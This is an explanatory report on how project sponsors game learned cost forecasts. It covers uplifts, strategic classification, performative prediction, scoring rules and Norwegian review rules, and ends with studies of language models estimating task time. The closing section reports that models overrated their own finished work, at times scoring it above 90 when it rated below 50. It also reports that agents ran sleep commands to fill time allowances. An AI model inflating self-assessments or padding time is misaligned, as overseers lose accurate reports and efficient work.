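If the records are sound, a model can correct for deliberate understatement without anyone detecting it. Suppose a railway will cost 1.4 billion. Its planners honestly expect 1.2 billion, and the sponsor lowers this to 1.0 billion to improve the chance of approval. If earlier projects followed the same pattern, their recorded overruns average 40 per cent, and adding 40 per cent to the new estimate gives the correct 1.4 billion. The correction would be the same if the planners had honestly expected 1.0 billion.

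Forecasters shade their estimates more often in some circumstances than others, so a learned model could tailor its correction to each project instead of applying a single uplift. Andalib and Mills report that about half of the 12 Norwegian projects with exceptional overruns had strong local promoters. People who would receive a project without paying for it often understated its cost or overstated its benefits. Other studies in the same review found larger overruns around elections and smaller ones in projects that local governments managed.

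A developer can record facts such as who pays for a project. Suppose projects overrun by 60 per cent when somebody else pays and by 20 per cent when the sponsor pays. With equal numbers of each, a single average uplift would be 40 per cent, which is too low for the first kind and too high for the second. A decision tree that splits on who pays would correct both errors by using the source of funding as a proxy for the incentive to understate costs.

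Correcting estimates this way depends on sponsors continuing to behave as they did in the projects used to train the model. A model trained on true outcomes learns how estimates usually relate to final costs, but the sponsor of the next project can change that relationship by submitting a different estimate.

### What happens when sponsors react

Suppose a government approves railways only if their corrected forecast is at most 1.2 billion. One railway will cost 1.4 billion, its sponsor would normally submit an estimate of 1.0 billion, and the learned uplift is 40 per cent. The corrected forecast is 1.4 billion, so the government would rightly reject the project.

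The sponsor can work this out in advance, so it divides 1.2 billion by 1.4 and submits 0.857 billion instead. The corrected forecast is then 1.2 billion, and the government approves the railway. When it opens at a cost of 1.4 billion, the recorded overrun is 63 per cent of the submitted estimate. The developers retrain the model on the new result, but the next sponsor with a similar railway can repeat the calculation.

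| Uplift in force | Estimate submitted | Corrected forecast | True cost | Overrun in the records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 1.000bn | 1.4bn (rejected) | 1.4bn | None, because nobody builds it |
| 40% | 0.857bn | 1.2bn (approved) | 1.4bn | 63% |
| 63% | 0.735bn | 1.2bn (approved) | 1.4bn | 91% |
| 91% | 0.630bn | 1.2bn (approved) | 1.4bn | 122% |

Each retraining multiplies the corrected-to-submitted ratio by 1.4 ÷ 1.2, or about 1.17. After ten retrainings the uplift would be about 554 per cent, and a sponsor would have to submit an estimate of 0.18 billion. Somebody would surely object before estimates fell that low, but until then the retraining achieves nothing, because the government keeps approving railways at 1.2 billion and paying 1.4 billion for them.

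Sponsors who don't react are worse off. Suppose another railway will cost 1.1 billion, and its sponsor submits an estimate with the usual optimism, 0.786 billion. With an uplift of 40 per cent, the corrected forecast is 1.1 billion and the government approves the railway. With an uplift of 63 per cent, the forecast is 1.28 billion and the government rejects a railway it should have approved. This mistake never shows up in the records, because a rejected railway has no final cost. Its sponsor then has a reason to lower the next estimate too.

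The example assumes that developers retrain only on the newest projects. If they added one such railway to a class of 46 with an average overrun of 40 per cent, the average would rise only to 40.5 per cent. The uplift would stay fair to other sponsors for longer, but a sponsor could keep passing with nearly the same reduced estimate. British practice has been closer to this slower updating. The Department for Transport adopted its first uplifts in 2004 and later commissioned *Updating the evidence behind the optimism bias uplifts for transport appraisals*, which recalculated them from much more data. The paper lists strategic misrepresentation and economic incentives to see projects progress among the reasons for underestimation, so the new uplifts also reflect any shading in the newer records.

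### Features that are hard to shade

The sponsor succeeds in this example because the model multiplies a number that the sponsor chooses. A model could instead forecast the cost from facts outsiders can check, such as route length, ground conditions, station count and recent contract prices. If the model forecasts 1.4 billion from those facts, the sponsor can't change the forecast by cutting its own estimate to 0.857 billion.

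The drawback is that the model loses the useful information in the base estimate. Planners know things about a project that are missing from any table, and even badly biased estimates can put projects in roughly the right order. Suppose a model that uses the base estimate has a typical error of 20 per cent when sponsors don't react, and one that uses only checkable facts has a typical error of 35 per cent. If the errors follow a bell curve, the models would stop the following shares of railways that truly cost 1.4 billion:

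| Model | Sponsors don't react | Sponsors react |
|---|---|---|
| Uses the base estimate | 76% | 0% |
| Uses only checkable facts | 66% | 66% |

The less accurate model is much better once sponsors react, but it would wrongly stop 28 per cent of railways that truly cost 1.0 billion, compared with 16 per cent for the other model when sponsors don't react. A funder's choice between them should therefore depend on how likely sponsors are to react, as well as on each model's accuracy in a backtest.

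Few features are completely safe from manipulation. A sponsor can leave two stations out of the plan and add them after approval, much as the promoters in Oslo left out the roads. But a change is welcome if it also lowers the actual cost, as when a sponsor shortens a tunnel to get a lower forecast and then builds the shorter tunnel. A good feature is therefore one that a sponsor can't change without changing the cost too.

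### Strategic classification

Computer scientists call this kind of problem strategic classification. A classifier is a rule that sorts cases into groups, such as approve and reject. In strategic classification, the people it judges can change their features beforehand to get a better result, usually at some cost to themselves. A sponsor who would otherwise submit an estimate e chooses the estimate e′ that gives the highest value of:

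gain = value of approval (if e′ passes) − cost of changing e to e′

Suppose approval is worth 50 million to the sponsor, and each percentage point cut from the estimate costs 2 million in consultants' fees and the risk of exposure. With an uplift of 40 per cent, the sponsor of the 1.4 billion railway needs to cut the estimate by about 14 per cent, which is worthwhile at 29 million. With an uplift of 63 per cent, the sponsor needs to cut it by about 27 per cent, which would cost 53 million, and so gives up.

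But the uplift might not stay at 63 per cent. Once the shading stops, the only new records come from sponsors who never reacted, and their projects still overrun by 40 per cent. If the developers retrain on those records alone, the uplift falls back to 40 per cent and shading becomes worthwhile again. The model would keep switching between uplifts of 40 and 63 per cent.

### Performative prediction

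*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) developed a general theory of forecasts that change what they forecast. In its example, a bank expects a borrower to default and therefore charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. The paper shows that strategic classification is a special case of this theory. The idea is much older than machine learning. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026) traces it to economists and sociologists who wrote about economic forecasts between 1928 and 1954.

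In ordinary machine learning, developers assume that the data come from a fixed distribution D. In performative prediction, the distribution depends on the model in use. If θ stands for the model's settings (here, the uplift), then D(θ) is the distribution of estimates and outcomes when everyone knows that the government uses θ. The performative risk is the model's average loss on the data that its own use produces:

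PR(θ) = average of loss(Z; θ), with Z drawn from D(θ)

A model is performatively optimal if no other model has a lower performative risk. It is performatively stable if retraining on the data it produces gives the same model. Formally, θ* is stable if θ = θ* minimises the average of loss(Z; θ) with Z drawn from D(θ*), the distribution of data that θ* produces. Here Z is one record, such as a project's estimate and final cost.

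The uplift in the main example has no stable value because every sponsor reacts fully. Suppose instead that only half of the finished railways come from sponsors who react. The other half still overrun by 40 per cent and are cheap enough to pass anyway. If developers set each new uplift to the average overrun in the latest batch, it rises from 40 per cent to 52, 58 and 62 per cent, and eventually settles at 68 per cent.

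The model settles at an uplift of 68 per cent, which equals the average overrun but is wrong for both groups. The sponsors who react have overruns of 96 per cent, so their corrected forecasts of 1.2 billion are still 14 per cent below the true cost. The other sponsors' corrected forecasts are 20 per cent too high. A government that checked only the average would conclude that the correction was working perfectly. If more than six-sevenths of the railways came from sponsors who react, the uplift would never settle.

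Perdomo and colleagues prove a general version of this result. Retraining converges to a stable model if the loss function is suitably curved and a small change in the model causes only a small enough change in the data. Otherwise it may never converge. An approval limit can easily break the second condition, because a slight rise in the uplift may push a project over the limit and lead its sponsor to submit a quite different estimate. As *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning; Robustness, Fairness, Improvement & Causality* (2025) explains, the theory relies on this smoothness instead of describing what each person wants. That may be reasonable for hundreds of road schemes with different costs and limits, but much less so for a few megaprojects.

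Stable and optimal models can also differ. Perdomo and colleagues illustrate this with a biased coin whose chance of landing heads depends partly on the forecast. The model multiplies a feature by a weight to get its forecast. If the feature and the forecast each have an effect of 0.2, the stable weight is 0.25 but the optimal weight is about 0.33. The optimal model gives exaggerated forecasts because stronger forecasts make the coin more predictable.

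The same thing could happen with budgets. Suppose managers could build a railway for 1.3 billion but will spend whatever they receive. If the budget matches the forecast, forecasts of 1.6 billion and 1.5 billion would both prove exactly right, although the first would waste 0.3 billion and the second 0.2 billion. Minimising forecast error therefore doesn't necessarily help a government spend its money well.

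*The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) extends the theory to cases where predictions have such strong effects that a single stable model may not exist, or may be extremely hard to compute. It proves that algorithms that keep learning can still guarantee a form of stability, whatever the response to their predictions, if they do nearly as well over time as the best fixed model would have. This could stop the uplift from escalating or swinging back and forth. It would not by itself stop sponsors from shading, because a stable uplift can still be wrong about every project, as in the 68 per cent example.

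The 2023 survey *Performative Prediction*, which has the same main title as the original paper, covers two other extensions relevant to megaprojects. In one, people lose trust in a model whose predictions prove inaccurate, and so respond to it less. Funders might likewise start to ignore an uplift that has grown implausibly large. In the other, models are trained on their own output, and retraining converges if enough of the data comes from elsewhere. Similarly, a reference class is easier to keep stable when only a few of its estimates are shaded than when most sponsors have learned to shade theirs.

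### Where Kahneman and Flyvbjerg disagreed

The creators of RCF disagreed about how well it works against deliberate understatement. Kahneman told Park in 2015 that it tends to help if an independent agency does the checking, because the forecast is based directly on past results, so the sponsor's motives don't matter. Park contrasts this with Flyvbjerg's doubts.

Kahneman used "optimism bias" for anything that makes an estimate too optimistic, deliberate or not, while Flyvbjerg used it only for honest mistakes. A claim to correct "optimism bias" therefore covers deliberate distortion in Kahneman's sense but not in Flyvbjerg's.

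Their views were closer than this contrast suggests. In the 2006 article that Park cites, Flyvbjerg agrees that RCF can bypass strategic bias by going directly to outcomes. But he doubts that anyone will use it, because "the demand for accuracy is simply not there". A city that corrects its own forecast will lose its grant to a city that doesn't. Flyvbjerg therefore wants auditors or other independent bodies to review forecasts using RCF, which is close to Kahneman's condition.

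Both arguments overlook that, although the uplift comes from past outcomes, the sponsor still supplies the base estimate it multiplies. In the main example, an independent agency could apply an accurate 40 per cent uplift to the sponsor's 0.857 billion and still get 1.2 billion. Kahneman's condition is sufficient only if the agency also produces the base estimate or checks it closely. A learned model has the same weakness whenever the base estimate is one of its important features, as it usually is.

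### Do uplifts lead sponsors to lower their estimates?

Cantarelli and colleagues write that several studies have found reference class forecasting open to manipulation, because sponsors may submit lower estimates when they know an uplift will follow. The studies they cite make this plausible but offer little evidence of how often it happens.

*Unrealistic Project Goals* (Asadabadi and Zwikael, 2024) is mainly about exaggerated benefits, not understated costs. It criticises reference class forecasting and similar methods, and proposes correcting each promised benefit by a different amount. That may be a better way to correct exaggerated benefits, but the paper applies it to only one light rail project, which can't show how sponsors respond to a cost uplift.

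Love and colleagues claim more directly in *Homo Heuristicus* that people quickly work out the correction they expect and build it into their first estimates, but they support this with a single reference to behavioural research and do not measure it on projects. *Risk and Uncertainty in the Cost Contingency of Transport Projects* (Love, Ika and colleagues, 2024) calls uplifts redundant as a way of removing risk from cost estimates. Its argument is theoretical, and an uplift could be redundant for reasons unrelated to sponsors gaming it.

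Cantarelli and colleagues also draw on the management writers Eliyahu Goldratt and Robert Graham, and on Wachs's work on planners who "cooked" forecasts. Wachs's interviews are good evidence that some planners adjust their figures to reach a desired answer, but he conducted them long before Britain introduced its uplifts. Cantarelli and colleagues consider the objection that each sponsor can adjust its estimate this way only once, because the project then joins the reference class and raises the uplift. They reply that a repeating cycle of adjusted estimates would do little for accuracy, and leave the question of whether such a cycle occurs to future research.

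Park mentions Stephen Jenner's warning that planners may become more optimistic once they know that others will adjust their forecasts. The British results are the closest thing to a test of this. If sponsors had cut their estimates enough to cancel a 15 per cent road uplift fully, overruns measured from the corrected budgets should have stayed near the earlier average for roads, about 20 per cent. The average across Park's British projects, which were mostly roads, was 5 per cent.

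This is evidence against sponsors having cancelled the whole uplift, but they may still have shaded their estimates to cancel part of it. With only 39 projects and widely spread results, the average has a margin of error of about 12 percentage points either way. If sponsors had cancelled half of the uplift, the average would have been about 12 per cent, which is well within that margin. Planners may also have become better at estimating over the same period, which could have hidden some further shading.

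A better test would measure overruns from the estimates that sponsors submitted before anyone added the uplift. If those overruns grew after 2004 while comparable projects without uplifts showed no change, sponsors had probably started to lower their estimates to offset the correction. Researchers could also check whether an unusual number of corrected forecasts fall just below an approval limit. Honest estimates should not cluster there, although some sponsors might get under the limit by simplifying their designs.

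The Edinburgh tram provides firmer evidence of a different reaction. Its final business case dropped the RCF uplift, so the promoters had no need to lower their estimate to offset it. Love and colleagues nevertheless present the tram as a project that relied heavily on RCF and still failed. They compare a P80 forecast of £400 million with a reported cost of £776 million, but the forecast covered only one of the two lines then planned.

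### From reference classes to learned models

Nearly all of this is inference when applied to learned models. The tests on offshore oil and gas, Turkish buildings and Belgian construction projects used finished projects, whose sponsors had no chance to react to the forecasts. Hong Kong uses its warning system on live projects, but only after the government has funded them.

| How the stake can enter | Evidence from RCF | Evidence from learned models |
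|---|---|---|
| The records use a late baseline or estimate | Overruns shrink when measured from later budgets | One model for New York City learned current budgets instead of final costs |
| The sponsor picks a favourable class or model | The Edinburgh promoters sought a category with a lower uplift | Inferred |
| The sponsor ignores an unwelcome result | The final Edinburgh business case dropped the uplift | Inferred |
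| The sponsor lowers the estimate to offset the correction | Several researchers expect it, but none has measured it; British averages count against complete offsetting | Inferred |

The inference is strongest for a model that mostly adds a percentage to the base estimate, because it works almost the same way as RCF, where a sponsor can offset a published uplift with one division. It is less certain for a model with many features, because a sponsor can't easily work out how a thousand small decision trees will respond to a change in the plan.

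That protection disappears if the sponsor can run the model. The managers of the Transpennine Route Upgrade planned to rerun their model at will during the works. A sponsor who could do the same before approval could try many versions of a schedule and submit the one with the earliest forecast completion date. Some versions might be better plans, but others might differ only in wording. The British model of activity delays relies on task descriptions, so a planner who found wording that moved a risky task into a safer topic could reduce the forecast delay without changing any of the work.

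## Which rules and rewards would keep a learned forecast from being gamed?

A funder can pay forecasters for accuracy, or it can keep the forecast away from people who gain from approval. Statisticians have long known how to design payments that make honesty the best policy for a forecaster who wants nothing except the payment. A sponsor also wants the project, so such payments may not be enough to keep its forecast honest.

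### Paying for honest probabilities

A scoring rule turns a forecast and its outcome into a number, which can set a payment. In *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, Gneiting and Raftery (2005) call a rule proper if forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they believe, and strictly proper if every other report gives a worse expected score. The Brier score is strictly proper. It is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, so lower scores are better.

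Suppose a forecaster believes that a railway has a probability of 0.8 of exceeding its budget. The expected scores for an honest report and a rosy one are:

report 0.8: 0.8 × (1 − 0.8)² + 0.2 × (0 − 0.8)² = 0.16

report 0.3: 0.8 × (1 − 0.3)² + 0.2 × (0 − 0.3)² = 0.41

Reporting a probability of q while believing p adds (p − q)² to the expected Brier score, where lower is better. The penalty is 0.25 when the two differ by 0.5. Training a model on a proper score such as this one therefore does not push its forecasts towards optimism.

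Suppose a funder pays the sponsor £1 million multiplied by one minus the Brier score. Honesty earns £840,000 on average and the false report of 0.3 earns £590,000, so lying costs £250,000. But if the funder approves only projects with a stated overrun probability of 0.3 or less, and approval is worth £50 million to the sponsor, lying is still far more profitable. It pays whenever:

value of approval > size of the payment × (p − q)²

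To deter this sponsor, the funder would have to raise the payment from £1 million to more than £200 million. Even that would not deter a sponsor whose honest estimate is close to the limit. A sponsor who believes the probability is 0.35 needs to misstate it by only 0.05, which adds 0.0025 to the expected score, so deterring that sponsor would take a payment of £20 billion.

Boutilier (2011), in *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts*, illustrates the same conflict with a mayor who will move a ceremony indoors if rain is likely, and a weather forecaster related to the owner of the banquet hall. Boutilier's solution is to deduct the forecaster's private gain from the payment:

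payment = proper score − private gain from the decision

A sponsor who gains £50 million from approval would receive £50 million less whenever the funder approved, so the sponsor's total would depend only on the forecast's accuracy. But the funder has to know the gain, and the sponsor has a strong reason to hide it. Boutilier proves that if the funder knows each gain to within a range of £10 million, the forecaster can profit by at most £20 million from misreporting. Misreporting also does less harm when the forecast is close to the approval limit, because the funder is then nearly indifferent between approving and rejecting the project. A forecaster who has little at stake would be cheaper to ask.

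Another difficulty is that nobody can score the forecasts for rejected projects, because nobody learns what those projects would have cost. *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) recounts a proof that a decision-maker can still get honest forecasts for every option by choosing partly at random, so that each option has some chance of being chosen. Governments are unlikely to do this, since it could mean building a bad railway. The paper's alternative is to make several forecasters compete, so that one gains what another loses. That would cost much less, but the argument for it is theoretical.

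### A forecaster without a stake

Using an independent forecaster prevents the sponsor from commissioning several models and submitting the lowest result. The best evidence on independence comes from Norway, where external consultants have reviewed the cost estimates of large government projects since 2000. The finance ministry chooses the consultants, and nobody who has worked on a project may review it.

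Odeck, Welde and Volden (2015), in *The Impact of External Quality Assurance of Costs Estimates on Cost Overruns*, compared 18 large road projects from before the reform with 22 from after it. Measured against a budget set near P85, the average went from a 13 per cent overrun to an 11 per cent underrun, and the share of projects over budget fell from 72 to 27 per cent. Road projects under 100 million kroner, which were too small for review, showed no improvement, so not all Norwegian road estimates had become better. But large projects below the review threshold seem to have improved too. The reviews may have changed how agencies estimated all large projects, or something else may have helped.

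Bigger budgets could also explain part of the change, as in Britain. In *State of Norwegian Projects*, Klakegg (2025) dates the road agency's use of probability-based estimates to the mid-1990s, so some earlier budgets may have lacked a full P85 reserve.

Odeck and colleagues also conclude that the consultants were more accurate than the road authorities, whom they suspect of padding. Final costs averaged 3 per cent below the consultants' figures and 11 per cent below the authorities'. But these figures were P85 estimates, and most projects should cost less than their P85. If the costs followed a bell curve, the true P85 was about 7 per cent above the authorities' figure, so the authorities had set it too low. Costs would probably have exceeded the consultants' lower figures more often.

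Scoring a P85 forecast by its distance from the final cost rewards figures that half of all projects will exceed, when only 15% should exceed a P85. The quantile loss used to train P80 forecasts is a proper score for a P85 if it is set to the 85th percentile. A funder that judges independent forecasters by distance instead may replace a cautious one with an optimistic one.

Independence is also a matter of degree. According to NTNU's *Concept Research Programme*, seven groups of consultants hold the agreement to carry out Norway's reviews. The ministry responsible for a project and the finance ministry jointly commission each review. A consultant who wants more of this work may hesitate to criticize a project that the responsible ministry wants approved.

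### Inputs and models the sponsor can't change

An independent forecaster with an accurate model can still start from an estimate that was deliberately skewed. Norwegian reviewers therefore examine the agency's base estimate and produce their own.

The Norwegian Ministry of Finance's *The State project model* (2025) also requires the estimate to cover everything the project needs to work as intended, including equipment and training. Ministries should plan measures together if they naturally belong together, which would make it harder to move costs into a separate project, as happened with the roads around the Oslo Opera House. Agencies must also log each change during planning, with the reason and the name of whoever decided it. The log would show, for example, if a sponsor removed two stations before the forecast and restored them before the final investment decision.

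A funder could also collect the checkable facts itself, for instance by drilling its own boreholes along a tunnel route, and enter them into the model. Flyvbjerg and colleagues recommend that national audit offices and independent experts examine forecasts for major public projects, but they offer this as advice rather than a tested result. How well audits deter shading depends on how often they happen and how large the penalty is. If auditors check one approved project in five and always detect shading, the penalty has to exceed £250 million to outweigh a £50 million gain.

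Fixing the model before anyone sees the estimate stops the sponsor from choosing a favourable reference class. Denmark uses a simple version of this approach for roads and railways. Svejvig (2025), in *PROGRAM DENMARK*, reports that the rules add 50 per cent to the estimate at the first review and 30 per cent at the second, or 15 per cent for roads. Planners can't argue, as the Edinburgh tram's promoters did, that their project deserves a smaller percentage.

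A fixed percentage can also be badly wrong. In Svejvig's draft figures, the ten major roads approved under the Danish rules cost 42 per cent less than budgeted on average, and none overran. Twelve railway projects averaged 24 per cent under budget, with one overrun. The reserve alone can't explain the result for roads. If a road had a base estimate of 100 and a reserve of 30, coming in 42 per cent under budget would mean it cost about 75. The base estimates must have been high as well, or prices or plans must have changed. Svejvig warns that the data need much more checking, but if they are right, these budgets tied up money that other projects could have used.

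The funder could deposit the learned model and its training data with an independent body before sponsors submit their plans, and set a date for the next retraining. Sponsors should not be able to run the model themselves. But Boutilier shows that hiding the decision rule only weakens the incentive to misreport, since the forecaster can still guess roughly where the limit lies.

### Publishing forecasts and scoring them later

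Publishing forecasts and keeping a permanent record of estimates keeps a sponsor from quietly dropping an unwelcome forecast or erasing the original estimate when the project's baseline is reset. Norwegian agencies must send their own risk analysis, both external reviews and a final report on each project to a research programme at the Norwegian University of Science and Technology. The programme has followed more than 300 projects since 2000 and makes its data available to researchers.

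A forecaster's score becomes informative only after many projects. Suppose a forecaster's P80 budgets, which should hold 80 per cent of the time, hold only 60 per cent of the time. There is still a 38 per cent chance that at least seven out of ten projects will stay within budget, which looks much like the eight expected from an honest forecaster. A city that builds one metro in a generation will never have a meaningful score. Reputation is a better safeguard with consultancies and software companies that forecast hundreds of projects, provided somebody publishes all their forecasts and not just the successful ones.

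### Making sponsors share the overrun

A sponsor has less reason to submit a low forecast if it has to pay part of any overrun. Suppose a funder approves a railway at £1.2 billion and it costs £1.4 billion. A sponsor who gains £50 million from approval and pays a tenth of the £200 million overrun comes out £30 million ahead. If the sponsor pays half, it loses £50 million overall and would have done better not to understate the cost.

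Flyvbjerg and colleagues describe a 2006 British proposal of this kind. Local authorities would have paid at least 10 per cent of a transport project's cost, or 25 per cent for light rail. They would also have paid at least half of any cost increase within a set allowance and all of any increase beyond it. Such a rule works only if the sponsor believes it will be enforced, and a national government may find it hard to refuse help to a city that runs out of money with a railway half built. The politician who biased the forecast also doesn't pay personally.

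Flyvbjerg and colleagues also want private investors to provide at least a third of the capital without a state guarantee, so that someone with money at risk checks the forecast. But an example in the same article suggests that this check is unreliable. Eurotunnel, the private company behind the Channel Tunnel, told investors in 1987 that 10 per cent would be a reasonable allowance for unforeseen construction costs. The tunnel cost twice its forecast, adjusted for inflation. The investors had a lot to lose, but they don't seem to have had a better forecast than the company's.

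### When rewards for accuracy produce padding

Penalties for overruns can make forecasts too high, especially when the forecaster also does the work, because a builder who forecasts five years can make the forecast come true by taking five years. Most scoring rules are designed on the assumption that forecasters can't influence the outcome. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) quotes a 1956 version of this assumption, which also rules out influence by the person paying.

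In *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) examine forecasts that influence their own outcomes. They prove that for yes-or-no questions, if the forecast has only a limited effect on the outcome, a suitable scoring rule can make the report with the highest expected score as close as desired to what the forecaster will believe once the forecast is out. No scoring rule can guarantee this when there are more than two possible outcomes, as there are for a project's cost or completion date.

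*Hidden inefficiency* (Lorko, Servátka and Zhang, 2022) tested the problem in a Sydney laboratory. Each of 198 participants estimated how long it would take to find every letter S in five tables filled with S's and 5's, and then did the task. They repeated this twice. An on-screen timer let them check how long they had been working. An exact estimate earned them 20 Australian dollars, and each second of error reduced this by 10 cents. For speed, they earned 3,000 dollars divided by the number of seconds taken, so finishing in five minutes earned 10 dollars.

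Two groups alternated between pay for accuracy alone and pay for both accuracy and speed. One group of 59 started with accuracy alone, and another of 57 started with both. Two groups of 41 served as controls, one with pay for speed on top of a fixed fee and the other with only a fixed fee. By the third round, the participants had some practice at estimating:

| Reward in the third round | Average estimate | Average time taken | Average error |
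|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy only | 329 seconds | 343 seconds | 25 seconds |
| Accuracy and speed | 318 seconds | 312 seconds | 42 seconds |
| Speed and a fixed fee | 277 seconds | 286 seconds | 58 seconds |
| Fixed fee only | 373 seconds | 319 seconds | 71 seconds |

Over all three rounds, estimates were about 51 seconds higher and work took about 24 seconds longer when pay depended on accuracy alone than when it also depended on speed. The difference in accuracy was not statistically significant. Participants paid only for accuracy also checked the timer more often and slowed down on the last table. One of them expected to need about six minutes but allowed eight in the rounds without speed pay, because time did not matter.

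Adding a reward for speed reduced the padding and delay but did not eliminate them. Rewarding only speed made people fastest, but they underestimated how long they would take. A funder who wants a realistic schedule and quick work therefore has to reward both accuracy and speed.

A five-minute task is very different from building a railway, and the participants did not have to win approval. Lorko and colleagues suggest that rewarding accuracy might help where bidders are tempted to estimate too low, but they did not test this. They cite one study of real construction, Lewis and Bajari (2011), which found that Californian highway projects finished sooner when their contracts rewarded speed. Quality was the same, and the benefit to commuters was much larger than the extra payments.

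### Keeping the reserve away from the project team

A project team that receives a generous corrected budget in full may spend all of it, much as the participants used up their padded schedules. To prevent this, Norway gives the team less than parliament approves. The agency normally receives a target budget at P50, while parliament approves a ceiling at P85, minus the value of cuts the team could make if money ran short. Suppose the P50 is 10 billion kroner, the P85 is 11.5 billion and the possible cuts are worth 0.3 billion. Parliament then approves 11.2 billion, but the agency has to manage with 10 billion unless its ministry agrees to release more. The tiered reserve proposed for Hong Kong's roads follows the same principle.

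Klakegg reports that 94 Norwegian projects cost on average 4.4 per cent more than their P50 targets and 4.8 per cent less than their full budgets. These averages imply that the typical reserve was about 10 per cent of the target and that projects used a little under half of it. Large reserves therefore don't have to be spent in full. However, nobody can tell how much keeping the reserve out of project teams' control saved without a comparison to similar projects whose teams controlled the whole budget. The targets and full budgets were also slightly too low for their stated confidence levels, since only 41 per cent of projects met the P50 target and 74 per cent stayed within the full budget.

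### Government rules in 2025 and 2026

Norway's current rule, in effect since 21 November 2025, covers most government investments over 1 billion kroner, and digital projects over 300 million. External consultants must review each project before the government chooses a concept and again before parliament approves the money. The rule does not mention machine-learned forecasts. It requires an analysis of the project's own uncertainties, which is closer to the inside view, and relies on the reviewers' independence to keep that analysis from being skewed.

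The Danish rules, last revised in 2024, combine external review with fixed percentages. Britain's 2004 mandate relied on reference-class uplifts. Hong Kong uses automated forecasts, but only for projects that already have funding. None of these systems makes a learned forecast a condition of approval.

Norway's good results also come mostly from estimates made late in planning. The finance ministry's presentation *Norwegian state project model* lists rising costs in early planning as a challenge. In 2017 the ministry introduced a P50 target at the first review to control these costs. The 2025 rule keeps such a target for most projects, but the road agency sets its own target for individual roads only after the municipal plan, when costs may already have grown.

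Several of the largest builders are partly or wholly exempt. The state's railway company and its road-building company arrange their own checks after the government has chosen a concept, and the regional health authorities and the national grid company follow their own procedures throughout. These bodies can send their project data to the research programme but don't have to, so its records may miss some of the worst overruns.

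Ignoring a forecast has few formal consequences. Odeck and colleagues note that neither parliament nor the responsible ministry has to follow the consultants' recommendations. Under the 2025 rule, a ministry that departs from the usual P50 and P85 budgets must document its reasons, but there is no penalty for rejecting the reviewers' figures. Hong Kong escalates its most serious warnings to senior officials, but only once a project has funding.

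## What does this imply for AI-assisted forecasting in general?

Anyone can now ask a language model what a project will cost or how long it will take, without the outside reviewers and fixed percentages that Norway and Denmark rely on. Unlike a model fitted to project records, a language model learned mostly from human writing, which includes many optimistic plans. It also answers a particular user, who may hope to hear that their draft estimate is right. Either difference could make its forecasts too optimistic.

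### Estimates of task time

If language models had picked up the planning fallacy from their training text, they might underestimate how long their own work takes. Garikaparthi (2026), in *Can LLMs Perceive Time?*, tested this with four models and 68 tasks, ranging from a trivial program to a text-matching engine. Each model estimated how many seconds it would need, then did the task while being timed.

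In *AgentTime*, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026) tested newer models as agents, which use tools to work through a task in many steps. Their 222 tasks came from 18 existing collections and included programming, web research and slide editing. Each agent gave its forecast in one session and did the task in a separate session with no time limit, so the forecast could not influence the work.

| Study | Model | Forecast ÷ actual time |
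|---|---|---|
| Garikaparthi (median) | GPT-5 | 6.1 |
| | GPT-4o | 3.6 |
| | Qwen3-8B | 0.8 |
| | OLMo3-7B | 0.6 |
| Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (geometric mean) | GPT-5.6 Sol | about 3 |
| | GPT-6 Astra | 1.4 |
| | Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.3 |

In the first results, only the two OpenAI models gave estimates four to seven times too long, although Garikaparthi summarises the results as a whole that way. The two small open models usually underestimated, and their estimates had no clear relationship with the actual times. In the newer study, 83 per cent of Sol's forecasts were too high, as were 66 per cent of Astra's and 63 per cent of Fable's. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko call this overestimation the reverse of the planning fallacy.

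The models may be judging how long a task takes by how difficult it sounds. Garikaparthi picked 11 pairs in which the task labelled harder finished sooner, and GPT-5 identified the slower task in only two of them. Random guessing would score that low about 3 per cent of the time. But the study tested four models, and if all four were guessing, the chance that at least one would score that low is about 12 per cent. The other three models were right on about half the pairs.

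An earlier experiment in *AgentTime* shows how a poor forecast can look good by luck. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 had to rebuild existing programs from scratch, and both tended to guess that the work would take about an hour and a half, whatever the program. Opus took 85 minutes on average, so its guesses looked well calibrated. GPT-5.5 took 17.5 minutes, so its similar guesses were about four times too long.

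### A different error from optimism about a plan

Unlike a planner who overlooks past delays, a language model usually has no record of how long its own work took. As Garikaparthi explains, it has learned from text how long tasks take people, but it can't observe its own speed, which depends on the hardware, the network and the tools it uses. It therefore tends to estimate how long a person would take, even for work that a machine finishes in seconds. This error is closer to taking an outside view with the wrong reference class than to optimism. If Sol ran on hardware three times slower, its average overestimate would roughly disappear, but it would be no better at forecasting.

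The same model could still underestimate the cost of a railway, because that error would come from the project documents or from planners' writing in its training data. Asking a model about somebody else's work would therefore be a better test of the planning fallacy.

In *BRIDGE*, Liu, Gala and colleagues (2026) had Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 estimate from task descriptions how long a human expert would need. On Cybench, a set of hacking-contest problems, both models put the problems in roughly the right order but consistently overestimated the times. Part of the gap may arise because the recorded times are those of the first solver, and a typical expert would take longer.

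On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software repairs, each of the two models' estimates varied too little to separate the longer repairs from the shorter ones. This could matter more for megaprojects than the average error, because a model whose estimates cluster around the middle will underestimate the longest tasks even if it has no optimistic bias.

The Cybench result resembles Buehler and colleagues' finding that observers overestimated how long another student's assignment would take. None of these three studies gave a model a planner's schedule and compared the model's forecast with the actual outcome. They show that language models don't always underestimate time, but not whether the models would correct an optimistic project plan or repeat it.

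Models can also overestimate how long a task will take and still be too optimistic about the result. In the program-rebuilding experiment, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 overrated their finished work by about 20 percentage points on average. Sol sometimes gave itself a score in the mid-90s for work that scored below 50 per cent. Opus 5 underrated its work, typically by more than 10 points. A funder who checked only the forecast completion time would miss this error, much as a cost uplift doesn't account for cuts in scope.

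Long forecasts can themselves waste time if managers turn them into time allowances. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko also asked agents to work for set periods. Giving an agent about 16 times as long raised its score on only about a quarter of the tasks. In 14 of the 158 Astra runs that the researchers could classify, the agent ran a sleep command after it appeared to have finished. Lorko and colleagues' laboratory participants similarly used up their padded schedules.

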